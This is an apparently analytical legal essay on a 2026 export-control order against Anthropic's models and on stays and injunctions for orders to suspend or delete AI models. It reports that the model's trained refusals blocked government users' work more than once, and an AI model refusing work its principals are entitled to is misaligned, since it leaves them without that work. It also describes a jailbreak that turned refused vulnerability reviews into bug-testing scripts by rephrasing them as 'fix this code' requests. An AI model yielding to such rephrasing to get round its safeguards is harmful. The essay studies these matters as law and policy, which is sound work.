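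Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explained that the researchers had asked the models to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code with planted ones, for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

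More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Their support is weaker evidence on the technical question, because Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues in the field had not yet read the report, but it shows that defenders valued the models highly. Every day of the shutdown also kept the models from people who were using them to repair software.

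Later events partly contradicted Moussouris. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, the kind of damage Moussouris had predicted.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's position in the dispute over Amazon's report. The government's own tests and the five other companies' findings could still support a more serious assessment, but officials have described them to reporters only in general terms.

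### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls exports through published rules that list products, destinations and buyers. An is-informed letter skips that process and is not made public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of computer chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. A letter makes sense when a shipment is about to leave and a new rule would take months.

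Lutnick's letter was far broader, requiring a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Bloomberg's report of the text, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the requirement applied "until further notice" and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations.

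He relied on two provisions. One, section 744.22 of BIS's export regulations, allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner in every country.

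The other provision, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It permits interim controls, including those imposed by informing a single company. However, in the text reproduced by FindLaw, these controls apply to technology identified under an earlier part of the section, which calls for an interagency process with public notice and comment. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained 12 questions.

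Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, testified at a July hearing that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. His testimony leaves open whether the Commerce Department could skip the separate process for identifying an emerging technology.

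### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When somebody abroad uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. To treat this use as an export, the government has to show that the user receives controlled technology.

The same problem arises inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Mayer Brown added that three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which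 would give BIS power over such use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government's best reply is probably that a foreign user might extract part of the technology through distillation, without access to the weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reverse-engineering ordinary software. A determined engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

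Under another theory, the models' answers are the export. As Rozenshtein explained, the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for building a cyberweapon might well qualify. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not keep those answers from users, which was itself in dispute. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular outputs.

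Control over the weights has the strongest legal basis, because the weights are the technology. However, it would not have affected ordinary users. It would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the flaw. The department's reading seems to stretch its own regulations considerably, though Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

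### The exemption from ordinary review

An order with a weak legal basis would normally be easy to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which sets the default procedure for US agencies. The APA requires public notice and comment for most new rules, governs formal hearings, and lets courts overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code removes nearly all of this for export controls. It exempts the department's functions under the 2018 act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, which contain the definitions, the rules on rulemaking and hearings, and the whole chapter on judicial review.

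The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request records and sue if the department withholds them. It also does not cover civil penalties, which require a hearing first. Anthropic would therefore have had a right to a hearing if it had disobeyed the order and the department had tried to fine it, but the APA gave it no such right while it obeyed.

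Congress included a similar exemption in its 1979 export statute, but the arrangement now looks unusual. Donohue (2026) found that a growing share of national security agencies' decisions falls under the APA and that courts have narrowed its foreign affairs exception.

Two kinds of lawsuit remain possible. In the first, a company argues that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit accepted that such claims survive the exemption in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a case about a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region that the department had put on its export blacklist. But the court requires a plain violation of a clear statutory command, and the mill lost its bid for an injunction. A company in Anthropic's position could argue that "release" clearly excludes remote use, but the department would need only to show that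 the point is debatable.

Anthropic's other route is a due process claim under the Fifth Amendment, which still applies when a statute exempts a decision from the APA. In *Ralls*, too, Congress had barred review of the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit still heard the company's due process claim. Such a claim could win Anthropic notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, but the court would not decide whether the department had judged the danger correctly.

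BIS's *Appeal from an administrative action* also allows an appeal within the department: anyone directly harmed by one of the bureau's actions can ask the under secretary to reconsider it. In June the under secretary was Kessler, who had joined some of the calls with Amodei and whose boss, the secretary, had signed the letter. Even if the rule covers a letter from the secretary, few companies would expect such an appeal to succeed.

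### Notice and stated reasons

Anthropic received more warning than the Pentagon had given it. Amodei knew before the letter arrived that officials were worried about a jailbreak, and he argued directly to the decision-makers that the jailbreak was narrow. This was a rough prior hearing. Its main defect was that he had to answer a technical claim in an afternoon, without the technical details, while officials pressed him to take the model down.

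A slightly longer wait would probably have produced a much better answer. By that night, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order and checked whether other models could do the same things. If officials had given Anthropic the report at noon and allowed 48 hours for a reply, they would have had this comparison before deciding.

But waiting was also risky. By the government's account, six companies had already found a workaround, and officials could not know who else had. If attackers had used Fable 5 to find software flaws over the weekend, they would still have known about those flaws after a suspension on Monday. An official who believed that the public had access to the full abilities of Mythos had a reasonable case for acting on Friday. Under *Barry v. Barchi* and *FDIC v. Mallen*, such a decision calls for a prompt hearing afterwards, with a deadline.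 Technical staff did begin meeting quickly, but the meetings were negotiations, and nobody had to rule on Anthropic's objections by any date.

The letter contained less explanation than the conversation. Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. This repeated the legal test in section 744.22, and he gave no facts to support it. He did not explain how a jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 led to that risk. Anthropic had to infer the connection, and in its public statement that night it presented its account of the government's concern as its "understanding".

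A useful statement of reasons could have been very short, covering what Fable 5 did in the tests, why that would help a foreign military, and why other public models would not help as much. Anthropic could then have contested the last point with its own results. Short reasons also commit officials to a position, which makes it harder for them to replace a weak justification with a better one later.

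### Handling evidence that is secret

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Some material may have been properly classified, such as the NSA's testing methods or intelligence about a foreign service's plans. But the central document was a private company's research report, and Anthropic was soon able to show Moussouris what it believed to be that report. The exact prompts for a working jailbreak should be kept from the public, but it makes little sense to hide them from the developer, which has to block them.

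When part of a case is secret, an agency can give the company an unclassified summary. For Fable 5, the agency could have described the harmful task, how often the model completed it, how much human help the model needed and which other models failed at it. None of this would reveal an informant or a surveillance method. Moloney (2025) recommends a similar step for the export blacklist, where BIS often cites national security in broad terms. The committee in charge would give each listed party a factual justification.

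If a summary would leave out too much, a few of the company's representatives can see the full evidence after security vetting. The U.S. Code lets the president share classified information with some businesses subject to export controls and clear their staff to receive it, and President Trump delegated this power to the commerce secretary in 2018. Congress designed the power to help companies prevent forbidden exports, not contest orders. But Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance for its defence work, so finding someone who could read the evidence should have been fairly easy.

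Under a 2020 rule summarised by Global Compliance News, BIS can show classified material to the reviewing judge in private, without the other side present. This keeps the material secret but leaves nobody to challenge it. A judge reading test results alone could easily miss that a much weaker model gives the same answers. British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a vetted lawyer who sees the secret material and argues on the excluded party's behalf. In a case about an AI model, a vetted technical expert who can rerun the tests would probably help more.

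Someone also has to check that the material really is secret. In a 2025 Freedom of Information Act case reported by WorldECR (2025), BIS withheld documents, saying that they were classified top secret and that their release would cause "grave damage". The court found this explanation insufficient because BIS had not said why disclosure would be harmful.

### Whether the order fitted the risk

The order was both too broad and too narrow for the stated danger. It barred a nurse in Canada and Anthropic's own foreign engineers from using the models because of a risk from a handful of military intelligence services. Its terms did not stop American criminals from using the same jailbreak; only the worldwide shutdown did. If Lutnick wanted the models offline, as the official's account suggests, he used the foreign-access rule in place of a shutdown power he may not have had. A court reviewing the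 letter would then be examining a stated reason that differed somewhat from the real one.

Amazon's report also does not easily explain why the order included Mythos 5. A jailbreak matters most for a model with strong safeguards and millions of unknown users, and Mythos 5 had neither. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened export controls some weeks earlier because a foreign company with access to Mythos had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic had already ended that access, according to a source close to it. This concern fits an export control much better than the jailbreak does, and Anthropic could have answered it if the letter had briefly explained it.

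Officials could have considered narrower measures, such as suspending Fable 5 while leaving Mythos 5 with vetted American users, or blocking every request related to software security. Blocking those requests would have annoyed customers and might have missed well-disguised ones, but it would have kept the model available for other uses while the two sides studied the report.

### Treatment of similar models

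Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop new releases across the industry, because nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Reddie (2026) agreed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that perfect resistance is unattainable for now. Yet a US official reportedly said soon after the order that other companies were unlikely to face similar restrictions. Coming after the Pentagon's designation, this statement made some observers suspect that officials were targeting Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order. Sacks said the earlier feud had nothing to do with the order.

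The government could defend the difference in treatment if the jailbreak really did expose Mythos-level abilities, because a jailbroken GPT-5.5 would then be less dangerous. The department never published the right comparison, which is between what each model can do after a jailbreak. On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners at the government's request. That suggests a wider policy was forming, although OpenAI received a request before launch and Anthropic received an order with penalties three days after launch.

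### The way back

Applying for a licence, the formal way out of the order, was close to useless. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply but not what would persuade the department to grant a licence. Under section 744.22, BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. The applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use in question, and Anthropic presumably knew of none.

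Officials meanwhile gave reporters several different conditions. One said on 12 June that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could not do that work itself. Sacks said the next day that Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak, which the company could work on. By 15 June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough.

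Technical talks took place almost daily. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, because strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness.

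In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place, but did not describe them. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

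He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with the new classifier, which passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 returned to its approved American users. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, provide staff and computing power for joint testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

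Several of these promises go well beyond repairing one flaw. They may be worthwhile, because earlier testing could catch the next problem before release. But without published conditions for lifting an order, an outsider cannot tell whether the company met a safety requirement or made concessions to get the order lifted.

### A settlement without a verdict

The Commerce Department presented the quick outcome as a success, and in some ways it was. Once engineers from both sides examined the same evidence, they agreed on a repair in about two weeks. The quick return limited the damage to Anthropic and its customers, and a possibly dangerous model stayed offline during the work.

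The speed of the settlement is little evidence of whether the order was justified, because both sides would have wanted a quick deal whether the flaw was grave or trivial. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle even if it thought the order unlawful. As Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and an open conflict with the administration could have spoiled the sale. The government also had reasons to settle, because a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry and a court might have rejected the government's reading of "export".

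The repair shows that Anthropic could block the technique, which supports the officials who had asked for a fix. But if much weaker models can do the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 may have added little safety. A published test of how far the jailbreak unlocked Mythos-level abilities would resolve most of the disagreement.

The department still claims the power it used. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now know the department has "tools" at its disposal if they do not follow the voluntary testing process. A customer filed a lawsuit on 23 June disputing that remote access is an export, but a company that receives the next letter may have only an afternoon to decide whether to comply.

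## Pausing an order while a court reviews it

A developer that considers an order unlawful can obey it while suing. In the United States, filing the lawsuit does not stop the order, so the model stays off, or the contracts stay cancelled, for the months the case takes. Most developers would also ask the court to pause the order until it decides. Judges rule on that request quickly and with incomplete evidence. For a deletion order, their ruling can matter more than the final judgment because the model could be deleted before the case ends.

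### How a developer asks for a pause

Congress sends some challenges directly to a court of appeals. The developer files a petition for review there and a motion for a stay, with sworn statements and the key documents. The federal appellate rules normally require the developer to ask the agency for a stay first, unless that is impracticable. The agency responds, the developer replies, and three judges usually decide on the papers alone. Other challenges begin in a district court, where a single judge can question the lawyers in person and ask for more evidence. The developer requests a preliminary injunction from that judge. If it can't wait for a ruling, it can also request a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and usually lasts no more than a few weeks.

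Anthropic took both routes in March 2026 because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In California, it sued on 9 March and requested both a restraining order and an injunction. Judge Lin went straight to the injunction to give the government time to respond and herself a fuller record. According to her opinion, reproduced online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the government first gave Anthropic the Pentagon's memorandum on the supposed risk in its response of 17 March. Anthropic answered with two new declarations, and the government filed its rebuttal by the morning of the hearing on 24 March. Lin ruled two days later, 17 days after Anthropic had sued. The appeals court in Washington took 28 days. It received a stay motion on 11 March and a final reply on 23 March, and ruled on 8 April, according to the docket in the Clearinghouse's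 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A stay and an injunction often have the same practical effect, but a stay suspends the legal force of the order, while an injunction commands particular people to do or stop doing something. A judge can punish them for contempt if they disobey. For most agency decisions, section 705 of title 5 of the U.S. Code also lets a court postpone the date on which the agency's action takes effect, or preserve the existing situation, "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury". Courts generally apply the same test to stays, injunctions and relief under section 705.

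Congress exempted export controls from the chapter on judicial review, including section 705. So if Anthropic had challenged the June order against Fable 5, it would have needed an injunction, and few companies could prepare that case in a weekend.

An administrative stay pauses an order while judges consider a request for a longer pause. It is supposed to last a few days, and judges often grant it without deciding who is likely to win. In a 2024 dispute over a Texas immigration law, Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned that a court could avoid the normal test for a longer pause by leaving an administrative stay in place for too long. Without an administrative stay, a few more days of suspension would cost a model's developer some revenue, but an agency that had ordered a deletion might permanently delete the model before the judges ruled.

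A short pause can also help the government. When Lin granted the injunction, she delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to block it. Anthropic did not object to the delay. The D.C. Circuit did not grant Anthropic an administrative stay during the four weeks its motion was pending.

### The four questions a court asks

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). A court asks whether the challenger has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. The first two questions matter most. When the government is the opponent, judges combine the last two because they treat the government's interest as the public's.

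*Nken* shows how easily a court can misjudge what is reversible. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to stop his deportation while a court reviewed his case. The justices reasoned that deportation was not automatically irreparable because people who later won their cases could come back, and they relied on the government's assurance that it helped such people return. In 2012 the Justice Department wrote to the Court that this assurance had overstated what the government did. If an agency tells a judge that it can restore a model later, the judge should ask where the copy is and whether anyone has checked that it runs.

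The test for a preliminary injunction is almost identical. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a challenger must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It sided with the Navy mainly because senior officers had testified that the restrictions would make sailors less ready for combat. Developers face the same difficulty when an order concerns defence, because judges tend to accept what the military says it needs.

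American courts disagree about how far a very strong showing on one part of the test for an injunction can make up for a weak showing on another. The Ninth Circuit allows an injunction when the challenger raises serious questions about legality, would suffer much more than its opponent, and meets the other requirements. Other courts require the challenger to show that it will probably win. The difference could decide whether a court protects a model from deletion when the case against the order is reasonable but not especially strong.

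### When lost money counts as irreparable

Courts do not usually treat lost money as irreparable, however large the sum, because the losing party can repay it when the case ends. The D.C. Circuit has followed this rule since at least 1958. The rule prevents a company from stopping any costly regulation merely by pointing to the cost.

As an exception, the D.C. Circuit accepted in *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985) that a financial loss can be irreparable if it threatens the existence of the business. For example, a six-month suspension would bankrupt a start-up that sells a single model and has enough cash for four months, and a judgment in its favour would arrive after the staff had left. A company of Anthropic's size would find this argument much harder to make.

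Losses that nobody can be made to repay also count as irreparable. This exception matters a great deal in disputes with the federal government, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue to overturn an agency's decision but not to collect damages for it. Taken literally, the exception would cover almost every cost that an unlawful order causes. Some judges limit it by asking whether the loss is also serious relative to the company's size.

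Other losses are hard to measure in money. A customer that moves to a rival may never return, and nobody can say with confidence how much it would have spent. Courts therefore often accept damage to reputation and customer relationships as irreparable if the company has specific evidence of it. Many courts also treat a continuing violation of constitutional rights as irreparable in itself.

Deletion meets the test more easily than suspension does, because the developer cannot exactly replace what it loses and usually cannot get compensation from the government.

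### Comparing the cost of two mistakes

A judge who rules before all the evidence is in can make either of two mistakes: leaving an unlawful order in force or pausing a lawful one. In *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978), the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that judges should choose whichever course is likely to cause the smaller irreparable loss of rights. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. Applied to a government order, the rule is to pause it when

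p × loss from a wrongful order > (1 − p) × loss from a wrongful pause

where p is the chance that the order is unlawful. Each loss includes only what the final judgment could not repair.

Suppose an agency orders a developer to suspend a model and delete its weights. The court needs six months to decide the case and thinks there is a 30 percent chance the order is unlawful. A wrongful suspension would cost the developer and its customers $400 million that they could never recover. If the court wrongly paused the suspension, the model would do an expected $2 billion of harm during those six months.

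The figures for deletion are very different if the model stays off. A wrongful deletion would destroy weights worth $1 billion. A wrongful pause would cost $1 million in storage, plus an expected $50 million from the 0.5 percent chance that somebody steals the weights and does $10 billion of harm with them.

| Part of the order | Expected loss if it stays in force | Expected loss if the court pauses it | Better choice |
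|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.3 × $400 million = $120 million | 0.7 × $2 billion = $1.4 billion | Leave in force |
| Deletion | 0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million | 0.7 × $51 million = $36 million | Pause |

The court should therefore keep the model off but stop the agency from deleting it. The expected cost is $156 million, compared with $420 million if the whole order stays in force and at least $1.4 billion if the court pauses all of it. A judge does not have to pause either the whole order or none of it. Section 705 limits relief to what is needed to prevent irreparable injury, which here is the deletion.

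The result does not depend much on the 30 percent estimate. With these losses, pausing the suspension makes sense only if the order is more than 83 percent likely to be unlawful, while pausing the deletion makes sense above about 5 percent. Judges who disagree strongly about the merits could therefore still agree to pause the deletion but not the suspension. The chance of theft matters more, because if it were 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent, a wrongful pause of the deletion would cost $501 million and immediate deletion would be slightly better than pausing. Before accepting that result, a court should ask whether moving the weights somewhere safer would bring the risk back down.

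The same formula can count strongly against a pause. For example, an order might forbid a developer to publish a model's weights. Waiting six months would cost the developer $50 million if the order was unlawful, while publishing a dangerous model would do $5 billion of harm. Pausing the order would let the developer publish at once. On these figures, a court should pause the order only if it is about 99 percent sure that the order is unlawful.

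### Where the formula can mislead

The legal scholar Douglas Lichtman refined the rule in two articles. *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief* (2003) argues that courts should consider how reliable their estimates are as well as how large. This matters for AI models because the same disputed evidence often affects both sides of the calculation.

In the example above, the judge might be unsure whether a test result is genuine. If it is, the order is 90 percent likely to be lawful and pausing the suspension would do $4 billion of harm. If it is not, the order is 50 percent likely to be lawful and the pause would do no harm. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the averages are still 70 percent and $2 billion, and multiplying them still gives $1.4 billion. But the true expected loss is $1.8 billion, because the harm is greatest when the order is most likely to be lawful.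 Finding out whether the test result is genuine would help the judge more than refining either average.

Lichtman's *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) added that a mistaken ruling can give one side a gain it gets to keep. A developer that wrongly obtains a pause may earn six months of revenue and strengthen its position against competitors, so it has a reason to request one even when its case is hopeless. An agency can also benefit if an unlawful suspension stays in force, because the developer may accept conditions that the agency had no power to impose and may feel bound by them long afterwards. A court that counts only losses would miss both incentives to break the law.

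The formula also uses legality as a stand-in for danger, but an order can be unlawful even when the model is dangerous. For example, an agency may suspend a dangerous model without holding a required hearing. Pausing that order would do just as much harm as pausing a lawful one. If the only serious objection to the suspension in the example were a missing hearing, the expected cost of a pause would be the full $2 billion, not $1.4 billion. Ordering the agency to hold the hearing within days would probably be better than switching the model back on.

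A more basic objection is that judges cannot estimate any of these quantities. Judge Luther Swygert raised it in his dissent in the stapler case, where he feared that an equation would give a false impression of precision. Posner had said that he meant the equation as an aid to thinking and did not expect judges to calculate with it. The objection is strong when the loss is a small chance of a catastrophe, because raising the estimate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred changes the answer tenfold, and no court has good evidence for either figure. It is weaker against splitting an order, since a judge can see without numbers that a model in secure storage is less dangerous than one in public use.

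A developer with a 30 percent chance of success, however, has not shown that it will probably win, so a court that applies the test in *Nken* and *Winter* strictly could refuse to pause even the deletion. The court may still be able to protect the model under the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders to preserve their ability to decide a case. The Supreme Court relied on this power in *FTC v. Dean Foods* (1966), when it held that an appeals court could temporarily block a merger because the companies would be hard to separate afterwards. That reasoning fits deletion even better, though no court seems to have applied it to a model's weights.

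### Opposite answers for the same company

The two interim rulings on Anthropic came 13 days apart and reached opposite results. On 26 March, Lin found that the company would probably win its claims about free speech, due process and the procurement statute. That finding also did much to settle the other questions, because under Ninth Circuit law a likely constitutional violation counts as an irreparable injury and weighs heavily in assessing the public interest.

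She also had specific evidence of commercial damage. Three nearly completed deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed, and over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. The government did not dispute that Anthropic could not recover such losses from it.

The case shows how a vague threat can justify an injunction. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's announcement forbidding military contractors to do business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and could not explain why Hegseth had made it. But the government refused to promise never to enforce it. Lin therefore treated the danger as immediate, since customers could not safely ignore the announcement.

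The government's main argument against an injunction was that Anthropic might sabotage a model used in military systems. Lin avoided that risk by limiting her order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked the measures by President Trump and Hegseth and, under section 705, postponed the effective date of Hegseth's. It expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. Lin set the bond, the money a winning party deposits in case the injunction turns out to be wrong, at $100 because the government did not have to buy anything.

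The order took effect on 2 April. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, restored access to Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. So an interim ruling can undo much of an exclusion within days, at least if the buyers still want the product.

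Five days later, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under the other statute in its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult," declined to predict who would win, and based their refusal on the balance of harms alone.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it could not recover its losses even if it won, but they considered the harm mainly financial. In their view, an earlier hearing was valuable to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and the company had not shown that the designation had made it speak less freely. Anthropic's reassurances to customers also weakened its request for a stay. The judges quoted Amodei's public statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He had also told employees that the dispute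 had made the company look heroic to the public and had lifted its app to second place in the App Store.

The judges weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against the needs of a military at war. They wrote that a stay would force the Defense Department to continue dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical AI services, directly or through contractors. This is the most doubtful part of their reasoning, because Lin had blocked a similar designation without requiring the department to buy or use anything, and the appeals court could have tried the same condition. The court's best answer is probably that a stay would have let contractors keep using Claude in military work until the department negotiated a change with each of them.

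The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Lin judged the merits and dealt with a government-wide ban and a threat to every military contractor's other business. The D.C. Circuit postponed the merits and considered only the department's own supply chain. It also did not yet know whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, an important factual question that it told both sides to address in their briefs. In terms of the formula, Lin thought p was high and found almost no loss from a pause, while the appeals judges set p aside and considered the loss from a pause very large.

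The April order also left open whether the court had any power to grant a stay, because the judges did not need to decide that question. The government had suggested that the statute on judicial review took that power away. If a future court agreed, a company excluded under the statute could still win its case, but it could not have its exclusion paused while it waited.

### The September decision

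The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay but expedited the case, with briefs due within five weeks and a hearing on 19 May. It did not rule until 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition. Part of the delay arose because on 3 June the Pentagon rejected the company's request to reconsider. Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court asked for another round of briefs, which ended in August. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude from its systems expired at the start of September. Because there was no stay, the department could finish the removal before the court ruled on whether it was lawful.

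The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The central dispute was over the meaning of "supply chain risk" in a 2018 procurement statute. The definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add harmful functions or "otherwise manipulate" its design to deny or disrupt its use. The statute at issue in the California case refers to an "adversary" instead, and the judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that statute.

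CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority read the broader text. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully and "deny" to mean refuse. Neither word requires a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas noted that these restrictions had stopped the model from doing work for government users more than once, and that a recent argument over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

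Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch for models already delivered. The majority found this insufficient because the company shapes each new version and the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority's concern is fair in the long term, but it only weakly supports acting urgently.

The judges reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Lin on procedure. The 2018 statute requires notice before an exclusion but lets an agency head delay it for an "urgent national security interest". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that any mistake about urgency was harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, considered the company's response and confirmed the exclusion in June. Because Anthropic lost that later challenge, it could not show that an earlier one would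 have helped. The court also found that a later hearing was enough to satisfy due process because the department needed to act quickly.

This is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, where the same court said five weeks earlier that uncertainty counts against an agency that skips a required hearing. The main difference is that Anthropic received a later hearing and Hesai did not. But officials are slow to reverse a decision they have begun to carry out, so a failed request to reconsider is weak evidence of what they would have decided at the start. The majority's reasoning would also be unworkable for deletion, because no later hearing could undo it.

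The free speech claim failed. The majority agreed that the law protected Anthropic's public support for AI regulation, but held that the department had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her opinion, she read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, which excludes honest enforcement of a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems better suited to a statute about sabotage, although a department at war may need protection from a supplier's sincere refusals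 as much as from its lies, which favours the majority's reading.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions. Full courts rarely agree to such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. A rehearing would not suspend the designation unless the judges also granted the stay they refused in April.

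### The ostriches of Universal Ostrich Farms

No court has had to decide whether to pause the deletion of a leading AI model. A Canadian dispute over a flock of ostriches is similar because the order was irreversible, the government feared a serious danger, and the owners said the animals were unique. On 31 December 2024, tests found H5 avian flu in dead birds at Universal Ostrich Farms in Edgewood, British Columbia. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency decided within 41 minutes to have the whole flock killed and set a deadline of 1 February 2025. The farm had about 400 ostriches, of which 69 died during the outbreak.

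Canadian courts apply the three-part test from *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1994). The challenger must raise a serious issue and show irreparable harm, and the balance of convenience must favour a pause. An issue usually counts as serious if it is not frivolous, so the challenger does not have to show that it will probably win. This suits destruction orders rather well, because even a very low chance of success can justify pausing one.

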